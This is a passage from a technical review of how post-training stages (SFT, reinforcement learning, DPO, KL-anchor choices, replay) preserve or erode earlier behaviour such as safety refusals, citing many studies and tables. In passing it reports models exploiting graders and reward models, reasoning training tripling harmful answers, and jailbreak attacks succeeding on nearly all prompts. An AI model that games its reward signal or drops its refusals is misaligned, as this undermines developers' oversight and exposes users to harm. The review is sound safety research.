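Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of an exponential to the exponential of an average, implies that $C$ is never negative. $C$ is zero when all of a prompt's responses have the same reward, so the proof doesn't show that the loss always rises.

The result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. $C$ is just the KL divergence between the SFT model and the optimum, averaged over prompts, with the SFT model as the first argument. If a model already fits its data perfectly, any change makes the fit worse, even a change for the better. Suppose 90% of responses to a request for a phishing email are refusals, both in the SFT data and from the model. The SFT loss on that prompt rises by 0.23 nats if reinforcement learning lowers the refusal rate to 60%, but it also rises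 by 0.14 nats if reinforcement learning raises the rate to 99%.

The second theorem needs a stronger assumption, that reinforcement learning ended at a peak where any nearby model earns less reward. It also assumes that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. It follows immediately that SFT lowers the reward, but the first assumption already contains most of that conclusion. Runs with a KL penalty don't generally end at such a peak, because the penalty keeps the model short of the highest reward, so a little SFT on correct answers could raise the reward.

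Niu and colleagues tested both orders of SFT and reinforcement learning by training Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the SFT loss on test examples jumped and eventually exceeded the base model's. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, accuracy ended at about 67.2%, compared with 69.5% for the base model. That drop in accuracy is a loss of ability, not only of fit. But the experiment covered only one task and one model and didn't measure safety. Since both orders did harm, it also gives no reason to prefer either.

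### Putting safety last

Developers who worry that later stages will erase safety can teach it last, but the model then loses some of what it learned earlier. Plaut's agents lost most of the benefit of their helpfulness training when safety training followed it. Researchers call the equivalent loss in reasoning models the safety tax, which *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines as the drop in reasoning performance between the start and the end of safety training.

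The term comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long written-out reasoning. The reasoning score is the average of three benchmarks, and the last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

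| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Harmon and colleagues found that the s1.1 models forgot very little, so a training stage can preserve most of a model's knowledge while badly damaging its safety. This is a good reason not to treat studies of forgotten facts as evidence about refusals.

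DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but lowered reasoning scores by more than the earlier training had raised them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when one stage follows the other, but their own results suggest it can sometimes be mostly avoided. SafeChain made a DeepSeek model somewhat safer while lowering its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1 point, possibly because the dataset's reasoning came from a related model. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the score by 8 points and produced no safety gain.

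The training was also unusually harsh, with a learning rate ten times that of Tülu 3 8B's SFT and no mathematics or other ordinary tasks. Five passes over 1,000 examples of short thoughts followed by refusals would teach almost any model to stop thinking at length. DeepSeek, by contrast, ended R1's training with reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Huang and colleagues note that this stage also continued to train reasoning.

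#### The same safety prompts, two methods

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning as the final safety stage. They used the prompts of a safety dataset called STAR-1 for both. In the SFT runs, the model imitated the dataset's responses. In the reinforcement learning runs, it wrote its own, and a reward model scored them. They also tried SFT on two other safety datasets. "Refusals" is the share of risky requests refused on AIR-Bench, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition:

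| Safety training | R1-Distill 7B: refusals | R1-Distill 7B: AIME | Qwen3 8B: refusals | Qwen3 8B: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46.3 | 40% | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 42.6 | 29% | 67.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 39.6 | 43% | 60.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 46.9 | 51% | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 49.5 | 58% | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning had the best results in every column, though Qwen3 8B lost about a point on GPQA. But the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. SFT on STAR-1 improved refusals on both models with almost no loss in competition mathematics, while SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3 8B's mathematics score by 14 points and raised its safety score by only 3. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3 8B less safe. Jia and colleagues trained longer on STAR-1 than on the other two datasets, so the comparison between datasets isn't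 exact.

Neither team tested whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be over-refusal.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two main approaches to reducing the tax: building better safety data and changing the training method, for example by freezing the weights most important to reasoning. The method in *SAVeR$^2$* combines the two. It starts with a short round of SFT on safety reasoning, selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

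### What should come before reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues compared starting points for the last stage of Olmo 3 Think 7B. They ran RLVR once from the SFT model and once from the model that had also been through DPO. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The DPO model led by an average of 2.6 points before RLVR and 2.2 points after it, a persistence of 0.85. The results on individual tests fit the third view well, because earlier training seems to matter most where the later stage has little effect. On tests that RLVR didn't improve, such as open-ended chat, the DPO model often kept its lead. On some tests that RLVR targeted directly, the two models ended at about the same level.

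Refusals are usually in that position when the last stage rewards mathematics, so the pattern is mildly encouraging. But these are single runs, and none of the ten benchmarks measures safety. The comparison also doesn't include RLVR followed by DPO, so it shows that adding DPO helped but not whether DPO has to come first.

### Training on several objectives at once

Training for all the objectives in one stage avoids the problem of order. Wachi and colleagues proved that separate stages and a weighted sum of rewards share the same optimum, so in theory the choice between them makes no difference. It matters in practice because training stops well short of the optimum, and a mixed run keeps correcting the model on every objective.

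Ettinger and colleagues saw the benefit of mixing tasks in reinforcement learning. When they trained only on precise instructions, the model's instruction-following scores rose but its chat scores fell. With a mixture of tasks, the model did about as well on instructions and kept its chat score. It earned lower rewards during mixed training than in the single-task runs, which the team takes as a sign that it was exploiting the graders less.

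Replay, which ends training with old material, takes less compute. Wang and colleagues tried it after their four stages had damaged the model. They trained a separate expert on each task, collected its successful attempts, and used all of these for SFT on the final model. They compared this with distillation, in which the copy of the model saved from each stage was the teacher for that stage's task.

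| | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With replay | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| With distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Separate adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Replay restored performance on mathematics and search but lowered the instruction-following score by 31 points, even though instruction-following examples made up the largest share of the replayed data. Evidently, replaying a model's old successes doesn't guarantee that it will keep the skill. Distillation recovered nearly as much and lost far less.

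The method in the last row avoids the conflict altogether by giving each task its own LoRA adapter and switching between adapters according to the tools and instructions in use. This suits skills that belong to one setting, but it is less suitable for safety because a harmful request can appear in any setting.

These experiments measured only abilities, and replaying safety data may work differently. It would at least require less infrastructure than replaying an agent task by reinforcement learning, which means keeping the task's tools and graders running. Old safety training may need only a file of requests and good answers, but those answers have to teach safe behavior. The Tülu 3 team reused safety prompts in DPO without rating the responses for harmlessness, and safety fell. Safety improved in Olmo 3's Instruct SFT, which included examples that taught it directly.

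## Whether the anchor or the training data does the preserving

The three camps disagree first about why reinforcement learning so often leaves earlier behaviour alone. If the anchor (the KL penalty) is responsible, removing it should make models forget more, and strengthening it should make them forget less. There are already reasons to doubt this explanation. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no penalty, Cho and colleagues' penalty was close to zero, and Plaut argued that the anchor couldn't explain why safety persisted in agents. The main alternative explanation is the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it has just written (on-policy data), while in SFT it usually imitates someone else's.

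### Training with and without the penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations on Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, which was following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving arithmetic puzzles. In the SFT runs, the model imitated correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In the reinforcement learning runs, which used GRPO, it generated its own answers and received a reward of 1 for each correct one. The table gives the percentage points gained on the training task and the average lost on five other tests, where a negative loss is an improvement.

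| Model and task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

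These runs used a penalty weight, beta, of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, the trade-off between gain and loss stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Llama models also lost the most under reinforcement learning when trained on instructions, so perhaps the penalty matters only when there is some forgetting to prevent.

Using fresh data made a bigger difference. SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the team collected new answers at the start of every pass through the data, the model matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This is better evidence for the data explanation than the table because the training method stayed the same, whereas SFT and reinforcement learning differ in many ways.

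Two of the five other tests measured safety, but the published losses are averages over all five. Llama's average loss of 3.4 points could reflect a loss of 8.5 points on each safety test and no change on the other three.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Chen and colleagues explain their result with a simple example in which responses are points on a line. The desired distribution has two humps, a large one at −3 for old behaviour and a small one at 3.5 for the new task. The model starts with a large hump near −3 and a small one at 0.5, which training has to move to 3.5.

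SFT draws its examples from the new hump. The model first stretches its small hump towards them, then shifts probability away from the old hump to cover them. By the time it has learned 90% of the new task, its overlap with the old hump has fallen by 0.12. Reinforcement learning draws examples from the model itself. Most of these land in the old hump, where the model already nearly matches the target and has little to correct. The rest push the small hump to the right, and the old one barely moves. Reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too when the new hump was further away. When the model started with only one hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT, 0.70 against 0.64.

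SFT and reinforcement learning correspond to two directions of KL divergence. SFT corresponds to forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which averages over the target's responses. Reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, which averages over the model's own responses. The usual penalty is also a reverse KL, with the anchor as the target.

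Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan work out what each direction does to old behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent asks before deleting anything 75% of the time, which is the old behaviour, and otherwise deletes at once. Let $w$ be the probability that it asks. If the two kinds of response don't overlap, and every SFT example shows an immediate deletion, the part of the forward KL that depends on $w$ is

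$$\ln\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This is 1.39 when $w$ is 0.75, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero when the agent never asks. SFT therefore drives $w$ to zero, however well the agent knows how to ask. Now take the reverse KL to a target that asks 75% of the time:

$$w\ln\frac{w}{0.75} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{0.25}$$

It is zero at 0.75, 0.14 at 0.5 and 1.39 at zero, so training keeps the old proportion.

Whether the agent keeps asking depends on whether the target includes asking. The two calculations use different targets, so they don't show that reverse KL is the safer direction. The paper also proves that if a share of the SFT examples show the old behaviour, the forward-KL optimum keeps exactly that share. If the target contains no asking, the reverse KL is infinite unless $w$ is zero, so reverse KL would erase the behaviour as well.

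In reinforcement learning, the ideal model is the anchor reweighted by reward, so the old behaviour enters the target through the anchor. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that one recent method, TTT-Discover, can lose the old behaviour entirely if its KL anchor is too weak. The two-hump model therefore supports the view that the anchor preserves old behaviour, but it can't explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little forgetting in runs without a KL penalty.

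Even with the right target, a model learns only from the responses it samples. If the model asks 1% of the time, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no example of asking. Mixing in 5% old examples of asking reduces that chance to 2%, and weighting the samples to correct for the change keeps the objective the same.

### RL's Razor

GRPO could also explain the preservation without a penalty. If all the responses it compares for a prompt earn the same reward, it has nothing to reinforce and leaves the model unchanged, whereas SFT would still pull the model towards the wording of the example. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct wrong answers without changing which right answers the model prefers.

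Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) generalized this idea in *RL's Razor*, claiming that among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. They illustrate this with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the network answers "4" with probability 0.3, "8" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit otherwise. The perfectly accurate solution closest to the original raises the probabilities of "4" and "8" to 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. SFT on examples where the answer is always "8" can also reach perfect accuracy, but its divergence is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats.

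They go further and claim that the divergence measured on the new task predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. In the digit experiment, a single curve relating the two accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting for both SFT and reinforcement learning. For Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use with no KL penalty, the figure was 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the claim by changing the SFT data. For the digit task, they calculated the labels that would solve it with the least divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. If these results hold generally, forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, and on-policy data is just a convenient way to find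 a nearby one.

A law of this kind would link mathematics training to behaviour on other prompts, which Cho and colleagues' theorem does not do, but it may not be reliable enough. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in their own runs. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. SFT on the model's own earlier answers gave a divergence of only 3.0 but a slightly larger loss of 14.0 points. Pooling tasks whose divergences differ by a factor of hundreds may weaken the correlation, but the Qwen comparison involves only one task and one model.

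None of Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks tests refusals either, and as s1.1 showed, a model can keep its knowledge while losing its safety.

### Is it the learning rate?

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in their data, feedback and usual settings. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated some of these differences using distillation, where the training text can come from either the student or the teacher while everything else stays fixed. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students with 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, and varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

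The source of the text hardly affected forgetting. At a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting and barely reduced accuracy on the new task.

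This seriously challenges the data explanation but doesn't refute it. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate for SFT, which reduced forgetting, but the models learned the task less well, even with more training. The type of feedback may explain why the results differ. In distillation, the teacher corrects every token the student writes, including tokens in answers that were already right. A reward for correctness doesn't push the model from one answer to another that is equally good. If that is what protects old behaviour, on-policy text would help in reinforcement learning and do little in distillation. Piskorz and colleagues didn't test this, since none of their main runs used a reward.

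*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the training objective, rather than the data, does the preserving. The paper trains Qwen3 8B on its own answers after Gemini 2.5 Pro has corrected them, so the text stays close to what the model would write. Ordinary SFT on these answers still steadily eroded instruction-following. DPO didn't, and neither did a variant of SFT that uses DPO's anchor-based reward but no rejected answers. A likely reason is that DPO's logistic function flattens out once an answer is much more probable than it was under the reference model, so there is little to gain from raising its probability further, whereas SFT keeps raising it. If so, the anchor works by limiting how far training moves the model from the reference.

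Changing the subject matter of the training data does less to prevent forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal text with training on Tülu 3's general data and found no consistent difference in forgetting.

### A blunt tool

If divergence on the new task caused forgetting, penalizing that divergence during SFT should reduce forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested this by adding a reverse-KL penalty, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, when training Qwen3 8B on financial and scientific questions. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could slow learning of the new task without restoring what the model had lost.

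Earlier work on RLHF found the KL penalty inefficient. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model more helpful and harmless, and measured what it lost in reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the losses somewhat. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between alignment and lost abilities than any of these penalties. The model is long obsolete, but the comparison is useful because weight averaging, unlike the penalty, affects the model's answers to every prompt. Averaging isn't selective, though, so it also undoes some of what the later stage taught.

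#### Common and rare behaviour

The direction of the penalty causes another problem. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on unseen competition problems peaked, then continued training with that version as the anchor. With betas of 0.001 to 0.1, the score eventually fell. A beta of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped the model from improving. Higher betas sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, a sign that the model was dropping valid kinds of solution that the anchor still used.

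Reverse KL penalises missing responses as well as unlikely ones, so their statement that it penalises only the unlikely ones is slightly too strong. If a model drops a set of responses with total probability $f$ under the anchor, and keeps the rest in proportion, the reverse KL is $-\ln(1-f)$. Dropping a behaviour that the anchor shows 90% of the time gives a reverse KL of 2.3 nats, but dropping one that it shows 10% of the time gives only 0.11. The forward KL has no such ceiling. If the model still showed the 10% behaviour one time in a million, the forward KL would be about 1.06 nats, and it would keep rising as the behaviour became rarer. A reverse-KL penalty therefore protects an almost universal refusal much better than an occasional habit, such as warning a user about a risk.

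ARMOR's remedy is to drop the penalty and add a correct response from the anchor to each group of responses the model learns from, which in effect makes the anchor a source of training data. This stabilised the score, and a matching change to the objective let it keep rising.

#### Which prompts the penalty covers

A more basic limit is that the usual penalty applies only to the current stage's prompts. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), it can therefore prevent forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to those from earlier stages.

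*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what happens when the penalty does cover old prompts. Its models learned mathematics and then general chat, both by reinforcement learning. During the chat stage, the penalty applied to a stored set of up to 512 mathematics prompts and not to the chat prompts at all. These are average scores on three mathematics tests:

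| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| After, no penalty | 4.1 | 35.0 | 56.0 |
| After, reverse KL | 34.4 | 41.2 | 23.6 |
| After, forward KL | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.3 |
| After, correctness-conditioned KL | 36.4 | 52.5 | 62.2 |

The second row is evidence against the data explanation. The smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability even though all this training was on-policy. The chat stage was long, at 600 to 800 steps, and a reward model scored the answers, so the new task may have been further from the old one than any in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

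The forward KL penalty prevented much of the loss at every model size. The reverse KL penalty helped the two smaller models, but the largest, at 4B, ended up far worse than with no penalty. The team chose the coefficients by testing only the 1.7B model, so 0.001 may have been a poor setting for reverse KL at 4B.

The last row shows the paper's own method, correctness-conditioned KL. A full KL penalty discourages three kinds of change: in how often the model is right, in how it divides its probability among right answers, and in how it divides the rest among wrong ones. Correctness-conditioned KL penalizes only the second, so the model can shift probability away from wrong answers without a penalty. The forward-KL penalty preserved almost as much mathematical ability, and the new method's main advantage was that the models learned chat slightly better.

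If the narrower penalty were applied to safety, with "safe" in place of "correct", it would preserve how a model divides its probability among safe responses. In theory, it would not preserve how often the model gives a safe response, which a developer would care about most.

Forward KL on stored prompts is also close to replay, because it trains the model on responses the anchor generated. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found the two work about equally well. In one experiment, a tiny model learned four operations, one at a time, on short numbers, and examples it had generated itself from the earlier tasks eliminated forgetting. A KL penalty on these examples did slightly better than ordinary training on them.

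### What each side can still claim

The weak penalty in common use doesn't seem to be the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. But given what happened to the Qwen3 models in chat training, we can't conclude that on-policy data is enough to preserve behaviour. There is good evidence that anchoring to an earlier model can preserve behaviour when the penalty covers prompts that call for it, but little evidence that a penalty on mathematics prompts protects refusals.

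Almost all of this evidence concerns abilities. An experiment on safety could start from a safety-trained model, such as Tülu 3 8B after SFT, and train it on correct solutions to mathematics problems. In each version, the solutions would come from either a stronger model, the starting model, or the model being trained, sampled at regular intervals. The experiment would run each version with and without a KL penalty towards the starting model, at several learning rates, and compare models that had reached the same accuracy in mathematics. Another set of runs would apply the penalty to stored harmful requests instead of the mathematics problems.

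The experimenters would then measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and jailbreaks absent from training, and how often it refuses harmless requests. They would repeat the runs from a model without safety training to get the persistence measure $P$. If the training data preserves safety, the results should depend on the source of the solutions and hardly at all on the penalty. If the anchor preserves it, the penalty on mathematics should maintain refusals even when a stronger model wrote the solutions. If only the penalty on harmful requests helps, developers will have to include such requests in every later stage, whichever method they use.

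## Which earlier model to anchor to

A penalty that covers the right prompts still has to point towards the right model. In the earlier refusal example, anchoring the helpfulness stage to the base model instead of the safety-trained one lowered refusals from 65% to 3%. Developers have four main choices:

| Anchor | What it protects | What it lets go | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model in every stage | What SFT taught | What the stages in between taught | Slower improvement in long runs |
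| Output of the previous stage | Every earlier stage, unless later rewards outweigh it | The total distance from the SFT model | A new frozen copy for each stage |
| Copy replaced during the stage | The model at the last reset | The distance from the model that began the stage | Deciding when to reset |
| Running average of the weights | The model of the last few steps, at the settings tested so far | The model that began the stage | About 4% to 7% more training time |

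This applies only to ideal training on prompts that the penalty covers. Lambert and colleagues anchored Tülu 3's RLVR to the DPO model, which was less safe than the SFT model. In theory, anchoring it to the SFT model would have removed both the harm DPO did to safety and the abilities it added. In practice, switching the anchor would probably have made little difference, because the run started from the DPO weights and its prompts included no harmful requests.

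### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers often repeat RLHF in rounds. They collect new comparisons of the current model's responses, fit a new reward model and train again. Each round can start from the SFT model or from the model produced by the previous round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options over four rounds, using each round's starting model as its anchor. They trained a 410-million-parameter model against small reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, labelling the comparisons and scoring the results, so they could see when the trained model was exploiting flaws in a small reward model.

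Restarting from the SFT model every round was the most reliable option. When the team continued from the latest model instead, the large model's average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. With the same data selection method, runs that restarted from SFT improved every round. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady gains, but the results stayed below those from restarting, and it didn't fix the worst runs.

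Restarting discards what the model learned in earlier rounds, but it can relearn this from the comparisons collected in those rounds. Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest set or a fixed-size sample, especially at 50 to 200 nats from the SFT model. Combining the reward models helped less, although averaging their scores worked almost as well as combining the comparisons when each model had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. Gains levelled off after three rounds.

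This suggests keeping harmlessness comparisons in the pool so that every round trains on them again. But the study didn't test safety, and its models moved much further than those in most pipelines. In the first round, the score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats, whereas Tülu 3 70B stayed within 1 nat of its anchor during RLVR. Restarting is less necessary when a model has moved so little.

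### Why ProRL resets its anchor

Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), developed at NVIDIA, takes the opposite approach, keeping the trained weights and moving the anchor up to them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for diverging from the starting model grows until it dominates the objective. A reset makes the current model the anchor, which returns the penalty to zero.

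In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such a schedule for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction-following, with a beta of 0.0001. They reset the anchor when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than at fixed intervals.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
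|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained on everything except instruction-following | Scores rose, then fell near the end |
| 2 | Reset the anchor, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following | The model began repeating answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that didn't end properly | Gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Reset twice, doubled the responses per problem to 32 | Scores rose again |
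| 8 | Doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens, returned to 16 responses | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The finished model gained about 15% in mathematics, 14% in code, 25% in science and 55% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of tags.

These results don't show how much the anchor mattered, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of recent updates and the team often changed other settings at the same time. The usual explanation is also hard to reconcile with such a small beta. By the survey's formula, the penalty's effect on a token matches a typical reward signal only if the token is about 10,000 times as probable under the anchor as under the current model. GRPO's reward signals average zero within each group, so the penalty may make up most of the reported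 loss yet have little influence on the updates.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides better evidence for resets, comparing them with gradually weakening the penalty. Dividing beta by 2 in the second period, by 3 in the third and so on has the same theoretical optimum as resetting the anchor each period. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping beta constant, but resets worked better still. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the model near responses on which the reward model has already proved useful.

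An anchor can stabilise training without preserving earlier behaviour. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with GRPO and penalised them for moving away from an anchor, the model that wrote the latest batch. Without this penalty, errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. Because the anchor changes with each batch, the penalty prevents sudden changes but doesn't resist slow ones.

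The drawback of a reset is that the penalty no longer measures distance from the earlier model. Suppose a training stage lowers refusals from 90% to 60%. Before the reset, the divergence on those prompts is 0.31 nats, and the penalty pulls the model back towards refusing. After the reset, the divergence is zero, and it would rise to 0.23 nats if refusals recovered to 90%, so the penalty would oppose the recovery.

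Liu and colleagues report no safety tests. A developer who resets the anchor can keep the old model and measure divergence from it on harmful requests. This takes some computation but no further training, and it would reveal drift that the new penalty doesn't measure.

### Trust-region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Their trust-region variants update the anchor during training, either by periodically replacing it with the current model or by mixing the current weights into it at every step.

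DPO's updates on a pair of responses shrink as its logistic function flattens. Replacing the anchor resets the comparison, so the same pair produces a large update again. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this helps prevent a common DPO failure, in which both responses lose probability to text outside the dataset.

The variants often improved general performance. After training on the UltraFeedback dataset, an ordinary DPO version of Llama 3 8B won 18.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, after correction for answer length. Replacing the anchor every 32 steps raised this to 27.7%, and the running average raised it to 27.3%. The gains were smaller for a model that Meta had already post-trained, where replacement raised the win rate from 40.3% to 42.8% and the running average raised it to 43.5%. Updating too often could make the model worse. On a 2.8-billion-parameter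 model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, replacement every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO 51% of the time and won 30%.

The starting weights' share of these running averages shrinks quickly. In the Llama runs, each step gave the current weights 80% of the mixture, so after three steps the starting weights made up less than 1% of the anchor. Even if the current weights got only 10%, the lowest share tested, the starting weights' contribution would halve about every seven steps. A much slower average might retain more of the earlier model, but the team didn't try one.

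The finished models therefore ended up further from the SFT model. This wasn't necessarily bad, since at the same divergence the variants scored higher than ordinary DPO on an average of qualities that included harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4 on 150 provocative prompts. But harmlessness was part of what this stage taught, so the result shows how well the variants learned a current objective rather than whether they preserved an old one.

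The jailbreak tests provide even less evidence about preservation. The ReNeLLM attack succeeded 100% of the time against every model, and GPTFuzz's best template succeeded on 97% of questions for DPO and on 98% and 99% for its two trust-region variants. All the models resisted so little that the tests could hardly detect a loss of resistance, and the published comparison doesn't include the models before preference tuning.

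### When the anchor is a distilled model

Developers who want a small model often distil a large one first and then align the result. Cha and Cho (2025) argue for the opposite order in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distillation tends to keep common behaviour and drop rare behaviour. If it drops a behaviour the developers want, the distilled model will seldom produce that behaviour, so training will have few chances to reward it. An anchor that lacks the behaviour will also penalise the model for producing it.

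The first test used points on a plane, grouped in eight clusters. The larger model could represent six clusters, and its distilled versions could represent four or three. The reward favoured points near one particular cluster. Before alignment, the larger model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster version. Aligning the larger model and then distilling it gave higher rewards than the reverse order in almost all settings, with less variation over 20 runs. Training the distilled model for longer didn't close the gap.

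They then used SmolLM2 language models, training a 360-million-parameter model on text from a 1.7-billion-parameter one and distilling it into a 135-million-parameter model. The reward measured how likely a sentence was under a separate target model. Aligning before distillation again gave higher average rewards over three runs, with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

In both experiments, though, the preferred order also applied alignment to a larger model, and the difference in size could explain some of the advantage. A fairer test would compare two anchors of the same size, only one of which had lost the wanted behaviour.

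The sampling problem is also a more convincing obstacle than the penalty. Suppose the anchor gives a wanted response a probability of one in a million. If that response has a reward 1 higher than the alternatives, the optimal policy produces it more than half the time for any beta below about 0.07. But a run of 100,000 responses, the length of Tülu 3 8B's RLVR run, would have only about a 10% chance of containing it even once, even if every prompt called for it.

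At the start of DPO training, the model is still a copy of the anchor and every update is at full strength. Updates shrink only after training has made the better response considerably more likely than it was. Cha and Cho claim that updates nearly vanish when the anchor assigns the better response a very low probability, but this can't be true at the start of training.

Neither experiment tested safety. If distillation does drop rare behaviour, aligning first is also risky, because distillation could remove rare safe behaviours that the model learned during alignment.

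### Building earlier objectives into the new stage

A KL penalty resists both useful and harmful changes. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead includes the earlier objective in the new one. Any two models define a reward, so the models before and after a safety stage define a reward for safety. The next stage can then include a constraint that keeps this reward from falling too far.

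With $\pi_0$ the model before the first stage and $\pi_1$ the model after it, the second stage's optimum is

$$\pi_2(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_1(y)\left(\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{r_2(y)/\beta}$$

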